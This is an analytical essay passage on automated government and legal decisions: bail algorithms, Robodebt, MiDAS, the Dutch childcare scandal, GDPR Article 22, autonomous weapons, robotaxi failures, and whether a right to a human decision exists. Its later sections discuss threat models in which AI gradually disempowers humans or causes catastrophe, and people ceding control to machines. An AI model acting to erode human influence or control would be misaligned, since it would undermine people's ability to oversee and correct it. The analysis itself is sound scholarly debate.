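Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated letting the program rank everybody. The program would have released some defendants whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to assume that these people would behave like similar defendants whom judges had released. In the simulation, crime fell by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by 41.9% with no more crime. The true gains would be smaller if judges had noticed warning signs that weren't in the data, though the results held up under fairly extreme assumptions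 about such signs. The program could also achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

"Crime" in the New York results means failing to appear in court, the only risk the state's law let judges consider. The 24.7% reduction is therefore in missed court appearances, not in victims, although the simulation also showed less violent crime. The 41.9% reduction in jailing is easier to count as a gain in human welfare, because about 42 of every 100 people in jail awaiting trial could have been at home, and the average stay in New York was about two months.

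The researchers also trained a second program to predict the judges' decisions. Releasing people in the order this program predicted the judges would favour gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. When judges departed from their usual pattern, they mostly added error, whether because of mood or because of something striking but irrelevant about the defendant.

### Judges who overrule the score

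Kleinberg and colleagues expected judges to use such a program as advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who already did, in 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation, and overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They released more than half of the people whom the algorithm would have detained.

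A lenient judge may have more defendants who miss court or get arrested again simply because more of them are free. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same rate of release, using the records of judges who release nearly everybody to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better overriding it at random. Together, the judges raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 750 more people over three and a half years.

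The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, whereas the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A city could let only the better judges override the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify them.

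The judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. They seldom asked the defendant anything. Supporters of human judgment can fairly object that this was a poor test of it, but a rule requiring a human decision allowed judges to decide this way.

Recommendations also seem to change how much blame a judge expects. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice will get less blame if that person then commits a violent crime. If so, judges had been jailing some defendants mainly to protect their own reputations.

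### Michigan, Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits

The gains in the New York study come from a simulation. Three governments that automated decisions for real did enormous damage.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that compared claimants' records with employers' and flagged discrepancies. The system then sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize wages and tax refunds. Until August 2015, MiDAS could determine that a claimant had committed fraud without any employee looking at the case.

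The agency later reviewed its findings and determined that 85% of the 40,195 made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. Together that is about 44,000 false accusations. These figures are the best evidence from any of the three scandals that removing people made decisions worse, though they don't prove that employees halved the error rate, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even so, an employee's involvement gave little protection. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

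Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office recorded it by the year. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated any difference from the fortnightly reports as a likely overpayment. Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging the A$26,000 over the year gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing and was fully entitled to help.

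Before Robodebt, officers looked into such differences themselves and could ask employers for records. The scheme made recipients disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. The connection between decision and death was much more direct here than in the disability appeals, though these deaths may also have had other causes. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

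Robodebt's program did the division correctly, so better software would not have saved the scheme. Fortnightly pay records would have helped by making averaging unnecessary. But the scheme went ahead even though the department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging lacked a legal basis. From 2017 members of the appeals tribunal rejected averaging in individual cases, and the department neither challenged those rulings in court nor changed its method.

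The Dutch tax authority kept officials involved when it automated checks on childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials manually checked the riskiest. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials were not told why the model had picked a family. The model counted not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk, which the country's data-protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory.

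The worst harm came from a rule that had nothing to do with the model. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves, officials took back the whole benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't document €500 of its own payments had to repay all €10,000. The highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. A fairer model would have chosen different families to investigate, but officials would still have applied the same rule to them. In 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

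### What the scandals do to the argument

Supporters of automated decisions can reply that their argument never justified MiDAS or Robodebt, because it applies only where a machine does less harm than people do, and nobody had shown that for either system. That is correct, and it means the argument can't justify deploying any system until someone has measured its harm against that of human officials.

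However, the scandals strengthen the argument that legislatures should require human decision-makers because officials will often be wrong about which machines are safe. Michigan's officials were wrong for almost two years and Australia's for more than four, despite lawyers, tribunals and thousands of complaints. The agencies were recovering money, so they had little reason to look for errors in their own favour.

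The limit on staff time that keeps disabled applicants waiting also protects people whom the government wrongly suspects. Officers who could review 20,000 cases a year could have applied the averaging method to only a small fraction of the people whom Robodebt reached. A country could therefore let a machine approve clear claims at once and have a person make every refusal and every demand for repayment. Wrong approvals would cost the public money, but they would leave nobody destitute. People whose claims the machine couldn't approve would wait longer than under full automation, and the arrangement would have stopped Robodebt only if officers had been free to reject the averaging method.

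### AI in government offices since 2025

Recent evidence mostly concerns AI that assists officials. In 2025 Britain's Home Office published an evaluation of two tools for asylum caseworkers. One summarised interview transcripts and saved about 23 minutes a case, but the Home Office had to discard 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete. The time saved is useful in a long queue, but it doesn't show that applicants got better decisions. An error in a summary could lead a caseworker to doubt an honest applicant.

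Amsterdam did more to test its software before relying on it. The city built a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and corrected it when early tests showed bias against people with a migrant background. In a live trial, other biases appeared and the model worked no better than caseworkers, so the city abandoned it. MIT Technology Review, which reported on the project with two partners in 2025, treated it as a failed attempt to build fair AI. The city had also compared the model with human caseworkers and acted on the result, which Michigan and Australia had not done with their systems.

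The American disability system uses automation most visibly on the telephone. According to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), automated systems now handle 40% of calls to the national number, and the average time to answer fell from 28 minutes in 2024 to 5.6 minutes in 2026. The Social Security Administration's own figures suggest that much of this improvement came from staff. Between October 2025 and April 2026, staff on the national line served 31% more callers than in the same months a year earlier, while self-service handled 47% fewer. The agency had moved 1,000 employees from local offices to the phones. Total calls also fell by 18%.

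The average wait time is also misleading. Romig and O'Connor point out that the agency records a wait of zero minutes for anyone who accepts a callback, though the typical callback takes more than an hour to come. The inspector general found that 25 million callers in 2025 never got through, and the average leaves them out.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General reports a more modest proposal for disability decisions themselves. Examiners sometimes have to work out whether an applicant's skills from past jobs would carry over to other work, which takes a five-step analysis. Some managers want AI to do part of this analysis and leave the decision to the examiner. This would reduce the delay while keeping the requirement that a human decide, and the agency could test it by comparing the AI's answers with examiners' answers on old claims.

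## Is there a right to a human decision when a machine would decide better?

In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at predicting which water pipes were defective. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to letting people choose, and they found far fewer defective pipes. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq cites this as one sign of public unease about machines and asks whether anything justifies a legal right to have a human decide.

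A right to a human decision matters only when the machine would decide better. Anyone can object to a less accurate machine on grounds of accuracy alone. A person who insists on a human decision even though the machine is more accurate needs some other reason, and that reason has to be important enough to justify the extra errors.

### The better-decision argument

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds no reason that supports a general right to a human decision. According to the better-decision argument, the state owes people the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Courts already work on a similar principle when they convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt. That standard allows some wrongful convictions, so the state can't promise every defendant the right answer, but it does owe them a process with acceptably few errors. If a machine makes fewer errors,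 the state fulfils that duty better by using it.

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to support letting everyone in her position appeal to a person. Huq replies that people whom the machine had rightly refused would appeal too, that wealth and education would probably affect who appealed, and that a reviewer couldn't always tell which appeals were justified.

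Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50 applicants, 25 appeal, and so do 100 of the other 950. A human reviewer who is right four times out of five grants 20 of the 25 good appeals and 20 of the 100 bad ones. There are still 50 errors, but now 30 are wrong refusals and 20 are wrong grants.

The appeals have not made the office more accurate, but they may still be worth having, because leaving a family homeless is usually a worse mistake than housing one that doesn't quite qualify. If there are too few homes, however, housing a family that doesn't qualify takes a home from another family in need, and the appeals lose this advantage.

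Huq would rather spend the money on audits and better data, which can correct an error for everyone, including people who never appeal. He suggests that the right people should have might be "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision". This approach works if the agency wants to find its errors, but the agencies behind MiDAS and Robodebt had little reason to look for theirs. Individual appeals exposed Robodebt's faulty method well before the government gave it up, so appeals can help even people who don't bring them.

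In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2024) endorsed the argument and predicted that people might one day demand machine decisions as a right. One of his examples is eBay, where customers who use the automated dispute system are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. Frequent customers also have more chances to get into a dispute, so this is weak evidence that customers like the system. A change in public taste would matter legally as well as commercially, because broad political support has helped justify new human rights in the past, according to Shany (2023).

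Both scholars make an exception for moral choices. Huq thought in 2020 that machines were unsuitable for any decision with an ethical element, which includes much of what courts do. But that limit was technical, and language models can now write competent moral arguments. If it was the only reason to keep machines out of the courts, that reason may not hold for long.

### What if nobody knows which decision is better?

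Courtney Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that the better-decision argument has a deeper fault, because it assumes we know what "better" means. Cox imagines a lawsuit that arises after a bystander hacks into an empty driverless car heading out of control toward a crowded intersection. She makes it turn right, the only way it will go, and it hits a cyclist. On one legal theory, the bystander owes the cyclist nothing, because she acted to save many people. On another, nobody may use one person's body to save others without paying for the damage. A judge could know every fact and still not know which theory is right. Cox calls this normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do.

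A program that decides such cases needs instructions. Cox gives two reasons why a builder who is unsure which theory is right should not simply pick the more likely one.

One problem is that a program that follows only the theory its builder thinks most likely can miss a safe answer. Suppose the builder has 51% confidence in a theory that allows either side to win, and 49% in a theory that allows only the plaintiff to win. A ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable under both theories, but the program might rule for the defendant.

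The other is that it ignores how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the builder is 90% sure that the defendant should win, and that a ruling for the plaintiff would then be a minor mistake. On the rival theory, with a 10% chance of being right, a ruling for the defendant would be a disaster. If the minor mistake counts as 1 and the disaster as 100, then:

expected harm of ruling for the plaintiff = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

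expected harm of ruling for the defendant = 0.1 × 100 = 10

The judge should rule for the plaintiff, even though the defendant is probably in the right. Cox warns that rival moral theories often have no common scale, so this calculation isn't always possible.

Cox would therefore ask how much to decide at once. Programming a machine in the usual way settles thousands of cases in advance, while a judge can decide one case and leave the next one open. Deciding in advance makes sense for driving, and human drivers do it too, with rules such as never swerving for a squirrel. In court, however, hard cases are often the ones that most need fresh thought.

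This is a good reply to anyone who wants to automate the courts, but it is much weaker on the roads or in a cancer clinic, where most people agree that fewer deaths and fewer missed tumours are better. It also doesn't show that human judges do well under normative uncertainty, since they too can follow a favourite theory and ignore the others. Cox also describes newer designs for machines that remain unsure of their goals, act cautiously and ask people questions. A machine like that might suit a courtroom better than a stubborn judge, though it would still need people to answer its questions.

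### What European law grants

The best-known right to a human decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a bank's refusal of a loan.

The exceptions are wide. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three: the person expressly consents, the automation is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Under the first two, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. A law that authorises automation must contain safeguards, but these need not include human review. The regulation doesn't apply to criminal investigations.

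The word "solely" limits the right further, because a decision falls outside Article 22 if a person genuinely reviews it before it takes effect. The article does not require that person to be more accurate than the machine.

*Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) explains that lawyers have read Article 22 either as a prohibition or as a right that individuals must invoke. If a bank makes 100,000 decisions a year outside the exceptions, its staff must review all of them under a prohibition, but only 2,000 under a right to ask if 2% of customers would request a review. The EU's Court of Justice read the article as a prohibition in 2023, in a case about credit scores. It also held that the score itself counts as the decision when a lender relies heavily on it, so a lender can't avoid the rule by having a clerk sign the form.

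That may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the article. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the new wording would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed their position on the wider package. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come.

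In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the purposes of the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed at all of them and that the law should find other ways to give people some control over what happens to them.

### Explanation

People who lose a benefit need to know why before they can challenge the decision, and the reason they get should be the real one. Machine-learning programs often can't supply that reason, because even their builders can't explain in plain terms how the inputs led to the result.

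Cox answers that conscientious judges can't always supply it either. In the lawsuit over the cyclist, a judge who found the two theories equally convincing might reasonably flip a coin. The judge couldn't admit this in the written opinion, because both theories reject a coin toss as a ground for the ruling. The opinion would give the arguments for whichever side won the toss, and nobody would learn how the judge had actually decided.

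A stated reason can still be useful, because an appeal court can check whether it justifies the result. The court could check a machine's stated reasons in the same way. The need for explanation therefore supports a right to reasons and a right to have a person look at them, but it gives little support to a rule that a person must approve every decision. The Dutch officials who checked childcare claims, for example, could not have told parents why the model had picked their claims.

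### Accountability

A person should have to answer for a decision that ruins someone's life. A machine can't lose its job, feel ashamed or go to prison, and if no person made the decision, everyone involved can blame the software.

But the person who answers for a decision need not be the person who made it. A minister can answer for a benefits program, and a manufacturer can answer for a car. Requiring a human approver may even make accountability worse. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An official with 30 seconds for each case is in roughly this position. Responsibility also doesn't reliably make people careful, as the trial of Chinese physicians showed.

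Fear of blame can also lead people to hand control to machines. In *Delegation, Relinquishment, and Responsibility*, Jason Millar and Ian Kerr consider "expert robots", machines that do a specialist's work better than the specialists. We rely on human experts because they are more likely to be right, so once a robot has the better record, we have the same reason to rely on the robot, even when it can't explain its decisions. A doctor who overrules the robot has to defend going against the evidence, while one who defers to it has an easy excuse. Millar and Kerr conclude that the evidence will put people under pressure to give up some control, and a society could lose control in this way without deciding to.

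A rule requiring human approval of a machine's decisions is likely to weaken as the machine improves, because the approver will have fewer good reasons to say no. Accountability is a better argument for putting a named official in charge of each system, with the power to switch it off, than for requiring approval. People also need some way to reach that official. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on the protections people have in court, in addition to rules for the system as a whole.

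### Dignity

Many people feel that a machine's judgment reduces them to a number. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the habit of citing human failings as a reason to automate. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, so a machine's good record at other tasks does not guarantee that it will make these decisions well.

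Huq doubts that human decisions are any more respectful than machine decisions. A welfare applicant may have to describe personal failures to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry and may dislike them. Some users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, have found it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Bail hearings as hurried as those in the study of 62 judges also seem to show little respect for the individual.

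People evidently differ about which kind of treatment is degrading, so dignity is a poor reason to ban automated decisions or to require a human to approve them. Either rule would force a human on applicants who would find the software less humiliating, whereas a right to ask for a human lets each person choose.

### Mercy and exceptions

No rule covers every situation, and a person can notice when a rule's writers didn't foresee a case. A person can also decide that someone who broke a rule deserves a second chance.

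Huq objects that mercy is a gift, so nobody can have a right to it. That is true of receiving mercy, but people can have a right to ask for something without having a right to get it. For example, a prisoner may have no right to parole but would still have good reason to complain if nobody read their application.

A more serious objection is that officials are often merciless, as in the Dutch childcare affair, or merciful to the wrong people. Officials also use discretion unevenly. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which had worked like a simple algorithm. Huq cites research that found differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies that found racial disparities grew too.

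The argument from mercy supports a right to ask a human to review the decision after the machine has made it, and the reviewer could be allowed only to make the outcome more lenient. The person asking would then not risk a harsher outcome, but other people could still be harmed, for example if the reviewer released somebody dangerous.

### Being judged by an equal

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for a reason to keep human decision-makers that would hold even if machines became more accurate than people at everything. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be liable to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that the neighbour could later sit on a jury in the juror's own case, but a machine will never stand trial or serve a sentence.

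This reason, unlike the others, requires a human to make the decision. An approver who usually accepts the machine's verdict would hardly satisfy it. But it fits juries much better than most officials. An asylum judge who was born a citizen will probably never need asylum, and a well-paid examiner may never need disability benefits. If role reversal were essential, many human decisions would fail too. The reason also doesn't apply when nobody is exercising authority over anyone else. A radiologist looking for a tumour isn't judging the patient as a fellow citizen, so one who could never get cancer wouldn't wrong the patient by making the diagnosis.

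### A car's braking and a prison sentence

The five reasons apply very differently to a car that must brake and a court that must sentence.

| Reason | A car's braking | A prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Useful after a crash, for repairs and compensation | The prisoner needs reasons in order to appeal |
| Accountability | The manufacturer can answer for the design | The state must answer for locking somebody up |
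| Dignity | Nobody is judging the pedestrian's character | The court condemns a person publicly |
| Mercy and exceptions | There is no time to ask for either | The offender's circumstances may justify a lighter sentence |
| Being judged by an equal | Nobody is exercising authority | Citizens are punishing a fellow citizen |

A car at 30 miles an hour travels 44 feet a second. If a person took a second and a half to approve the braking, the car would go another 66 feet first and might kill a pedestrian. None of the reasons in the table justifies that risk, and most don't apply to braking.

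Braking can still involve a moral choice, such as how much to endanger passengers to protect a pedestrian. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers such cases in *Why Should We Ever Automate Moral Decision Making?* He accepts that there is no agreed mathematical theory of morality, and that a system trained on human moral judgments would learn from flawed ones. But there are several reasons to expect AI systems to make decisions with a moral element. One is speed, since on the road the alternative to a rule chosen in advance is usually a driver's reflex rather than a wiser decision.

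Criminal sentencing can wait for a hearing, and it is only partly a matter of prediction. A program may estimate better than a judge whether someone will commit another crime, but that estimate doesn't determine how much punishment they deserve for the last one. Cox's objection is strongest here, because people disagree about what sentencing is for. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a sensible middle position. It allowed judges to consider a risk score but not to treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely live in the community.

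Even so, one study that Huq cites found that a federal defendant who happened to draw a harsh judge could get a sentence six months longer. A legislature could keep human judgment but prevent this by letting a machine set the maximum sentence in each case and allowing the judge only to go below it. Sentences would still vary with how lenient the judge was, but a harsh judge could no longer add six months.

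### Machines that kill

Weapons are the hardest case because both sides can claim to protect human life. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels no panic or desire for revenge. Arkin points to a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth said that they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property needlessly. He has supported a moratorium on using autonomous weapons until they can protect civilians better than soldiers do.

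Peter Asaro argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that no one may delegate the decision to kill to an automated process, because a person has to judge whether each killing is justified. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that if such a weapon committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine.

Suppose Arkin is right, and machines kill five civilians in every 100 attacks where soldiers would kill ten. Objections about faulty targeting would then be much weaker, but the total would still depend on how often armies attack. Huq, who generally opposes a right to human decisions, notes that keeping people involved might restrain the spread of lethal drones. If cheap machines led an army to make 300 attacks instead of 100, the machines would kill 15 civilians, where soldiers would have killed ten.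 So even if Arkin is right about each attack, machines would save civilians in this example only if the number of attacks less than doubled.

If the total falls as well, Sparrow's problem remains, but a government could reduce it by making commanders legally responsible for every weapon they release. Commanders might think that unfair, but they could refuse to use weapons they didn't trust.

Asaro's principle that no machine may decide to kill does not depend on any of these numbers. But it is supposed to respect mainly the intended targets, and the extra deaths it leads to are among bystanders. A child shot by a frightened soldier gains no dignity from the shooter being human. Anyone who still holds the principle has to accept those extra deaths, which is a tragic trade-off.

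Armies could avoid part of the choice between Arkin and Asaro by giving the machine a veto. A person would have to choose each attack, and the machine could only block it, for example if it detected civilians. Arkin's design included an "ethical governor" to stop unlawful attacks. The machine would never decide to kill anyone, but it could stop some of the shots that soldiers fire out of fear or anger. Armies would still face the choice where an enemy jams the radio link to the human operator, or where attacks come too fast for a person to respond.

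### Taking the risk yourself

All these reasons look stronger when the person who invokes them also bears the risk. An adult may refuse a life-saving operation, so it would be odd to forbid them to choose a less accurate doctor over a machine. A driver who refuses to let a machine take over also puts passengers, cyclists and pedestrians at risk, and they haven't agreed to it. Parents who insist on a human doctor for a sick child are somewhere in between, since they may suffer terribly from a mistake but the child could die from it.

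Even a patient's private choice can affect others if doctors are scarce, because other patients wait while a doctor sees someone who could have used the machine. A hospital could reasonably make people who want a doctor wait longer, provided the wait isn't so long that the choice becomes meaningless.

A right to ask for a human decision is different from a ban on machine decisions. Suppose that a machine misses a dangerous disease in ten of every 1,000 patients and a doctor misses it in 15. Of 10,000 patients, 3,000 want a doctor and 7,000 prefer the machine. If patients can choose, there will be 15 more missed cases than if the machine saw everyone, all among people who accepted the risk. If the law bans the machine, there will be 50 more, 35 of them among patients who wanted the machine.

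## What does a count of lives saved leave out?

A patient who insists on a doctor mostly risks her own health, and researchers can count the extra errors. Two other objections concern society as a whole. Machines that do better than people on an ordinary day might all fail on the same day. And a society that hands over many decisions, each for a good reason, might end up with little say over its own institutions. Average crash and error rates would not reveal either danger in advance. A defender of human decisions can therefore accept those rates and still hold that these dangers outweigh the lives lost.

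### When every car makes the same mistake

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation started a power cut in San Francisco that affected 130,000 homes and businesses and stranded Waymo's driverless cars. According to Fortune (2025), some of them stopped in the middle of intersections, and other cars had to swerve around them. A city official said stalled cars had impeded emergency vehicles, as Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell reported in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (2025).

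This was a correlated failure: many cars failed together because of a shared cause. Suppose a city has 1,000 drivers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of stalling in an intersection each day. On average one driver stalls per day, and six or more stall on the same day only about once in four or five years. Now suppose 1,000 driverless cars run the same software, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of a fault that stalls them all. The average is still one stalled car per day, but the city goes years without a stall and then has 1,000 on the same day.

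An ambulance can drive around one stalled robotaxi but may not get through hundreds, so the harm can grow faster than the number of failures. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire.

Human drivers' failures are sometimes correlated too. Snowstorms and New Year's Eve affect many drivers at once, and road deaths surged during the pandemic. But it is hard to think of anything that would suddenly leave every driver in a city not knowing how to cross an intersection.

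A good safety record is weak evidence about rare failures that affect a whole fleet at once. Suppose driverless cars save a country 1,000 lives in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 1-in-20 chance that a faulty update kills 5,000 people. Faulty updates would kill 250 people a year on average, so the cars would still save 750. But there is a 60% chance that a decade would pass without a disaster, and regulators would then overestimate the benefit by a third. The cars would do more harm than good only if the disaster killed more than 20,000 people.

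The San Francisco stoppage complicates the case for requiring human approval. O'Kane (2025) reports in *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* that Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. The cars all asked for confirmation at the same moment because they shared the same software, but the backlog Hoodline (2025) describes formed because people had to answer the requests.

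Waymo responded with an update to make its cars cross such intersections "more decisively". Nobody can correct a million human drivers overnight, though a faulty update could reach every car just as quickly. A regulator could require companies to test each update on a few cars first, or limit one company's share of a city's traffic. Either rule would address the shared cause without bringing back the deaths that human drivers cause.

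Hospitals could have the same problem. A second doctor may catch a rare disease that the first tends to miss, but if every hospital in a country uses the same model, a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same mistake again. This is a good reason for hospitals to buy different systems, and some reason to keep doctors who can diagnose without a model.

### Losing influence one handover at a time

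*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose their influence, an existential catastrophe, even if AI improves only in small steps and there is no accident or hostile machine. People influence governments and companies by voting, by choosing what to buy, and by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of the work, these institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.

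Suppose a government orders its welfare office to recover debts by a method that is probably illegal. If the scheme needs 10,000 officials, some of them may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If software does the work and 20 engineers maintain it, far fewer people are in a position to object. Replacing any one official barely changes that number, and each replacement may make the office faster and more accurate. An advocate who counted the benefits of each replacement separately would therefore approve them all, even though together they remove most of the people who could object.

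Some steps in the argument have more evidence than others. Organisations clearly do hand tasks to machines when that is cheaper or faster, as the Social Security Administration has done with many of its phone calls. AI companies are doing it too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's model Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that this and three other items on Calvin's list were ordinary business. Amodei may be right, but the theory is hard to test because a gradual loss of human influence would also look like ordinary business at every stage.

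The claim that institutions neglect people they don't need has some historical support. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil are less accountable to their citizens because they hardly need to tax them, though they disagree about how strong the effect is. No society has yet gone through the whole process, so the remaining two steps rest on reasoning alone: that losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce one another, and that people could not reverse them.

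*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI would make uninterrupted progress while people gradually lost power. The criticism is fair, because building advanced AI takes chip factories, power stations and investors, all of which depend on a fairly stable society. If people's loss of influence caused serious disorder, the disorder might stop the AI progress that was causing the loss. The criticism is weaker if people lose influence quietly, while the economy runs well and most of them are comfortable.

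In *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), the philosopher Gus Skorburg raises a more modest worry. Skorburg notes that Waymo's cars became reliable inside small areas with new roads and sunny weather, and expects most routes to reliable AI to involve rebuilding human work to suit the machines. An office rebuilt this way may be hard to change back. A benefits agency that has employed no examiners for ten years would have nobody left to train new ones if parliament voted to bring them back.

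Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, most requirements for human decision-makers would do little about the problem they describe. Officials who approve nearly everything the machine proposes keep their jobs but have little influence. Robodebt is also a warning, because the government continued the scheme for years even though it employed many people who knew it was wrong.

### How much safety would 30,000 lives have to buy?

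A defender of human control might say that even a small reduction in the danger is worth a great many road deaths. Suppose that requiring human drivers throughout the United States costs 30,000 lives a year, close to the upper limit that the crash data suggest, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people on Earth. The requirement saves more lives than it costs if

fall in the yearly chance of catastrophe > 30,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000375

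or about 4 in a million. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the requirement would need to remove only about one part in 267 of it. Counting future generations would lower the bar further. (A loss of influence that killed nobody would not enter this calculation at all, however bad it was.)

It is hard to see how requiring human drivers would lower the chance of catastrophe by even 4 in a million. Waymo's software drives cars. It doesn't run ministries or design new AI systems. A ban on driverless cars might slightly slow investment in AI or preserve a habit of insisting on human control, and drivers who kept their jobs could still strike. But a ban that visibly led to deaths could discredit more important precautions, and legislators who spend a session on taxis have less time for the companies building the most powerful models. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger,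 so the requirement could as easily raise the chance of catastrophe by 4 in a million as lower it.

Governments sometimes act on very small probabilities, and they are right to. Engineers design some dams to survive a flood expected only once in 10,000 years. But they have rainfall records and can calculate how much a larger spillway would help. No one has comparable data or a comparable way to calculate how taxi rules affect the chance of humanity ending.

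Without such evidence, the calculation can justify almost anything. Someone who guessed that banning chess computers would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100 million could defend the ban even if it caused 79 deaths a year. Someone who guessed the opposite could use the same reasoning to argue for putting a chess computer in every home. Neither guess has any support, whereas a well-supported estimate of 4 in a million would deserve to be taken seriously.

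Even a defender who trusts the guess should look for ways to get the same safety with fewer deaths. If testing powerful models before release also lowered the chance by 4 in a million, and the delay led to 100 deaths a year, testing would give the same protection with a three-hundredth as many deaths.

### Deaths from waiting

A count of lives saved can also leave out deaths that AI causes. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI could end.

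Andreessen's claim is too sweeping. Slowing down Robodebt would have spared people a great deal of suffering and perhaps saved lives. Murder also requires an intention to kill, and a legislator who delays a product out of caution has no such intention. Still, it is sensible to claim that delay can kill people and that someone should count those deaths.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs the lives that AI far more capable than people might save against the danger it poses. Such AI might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, but it might also kill everyone. Because about 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but would also be in danger without it.

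In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would raise the 40 years only to 60, x would have to be below a third.

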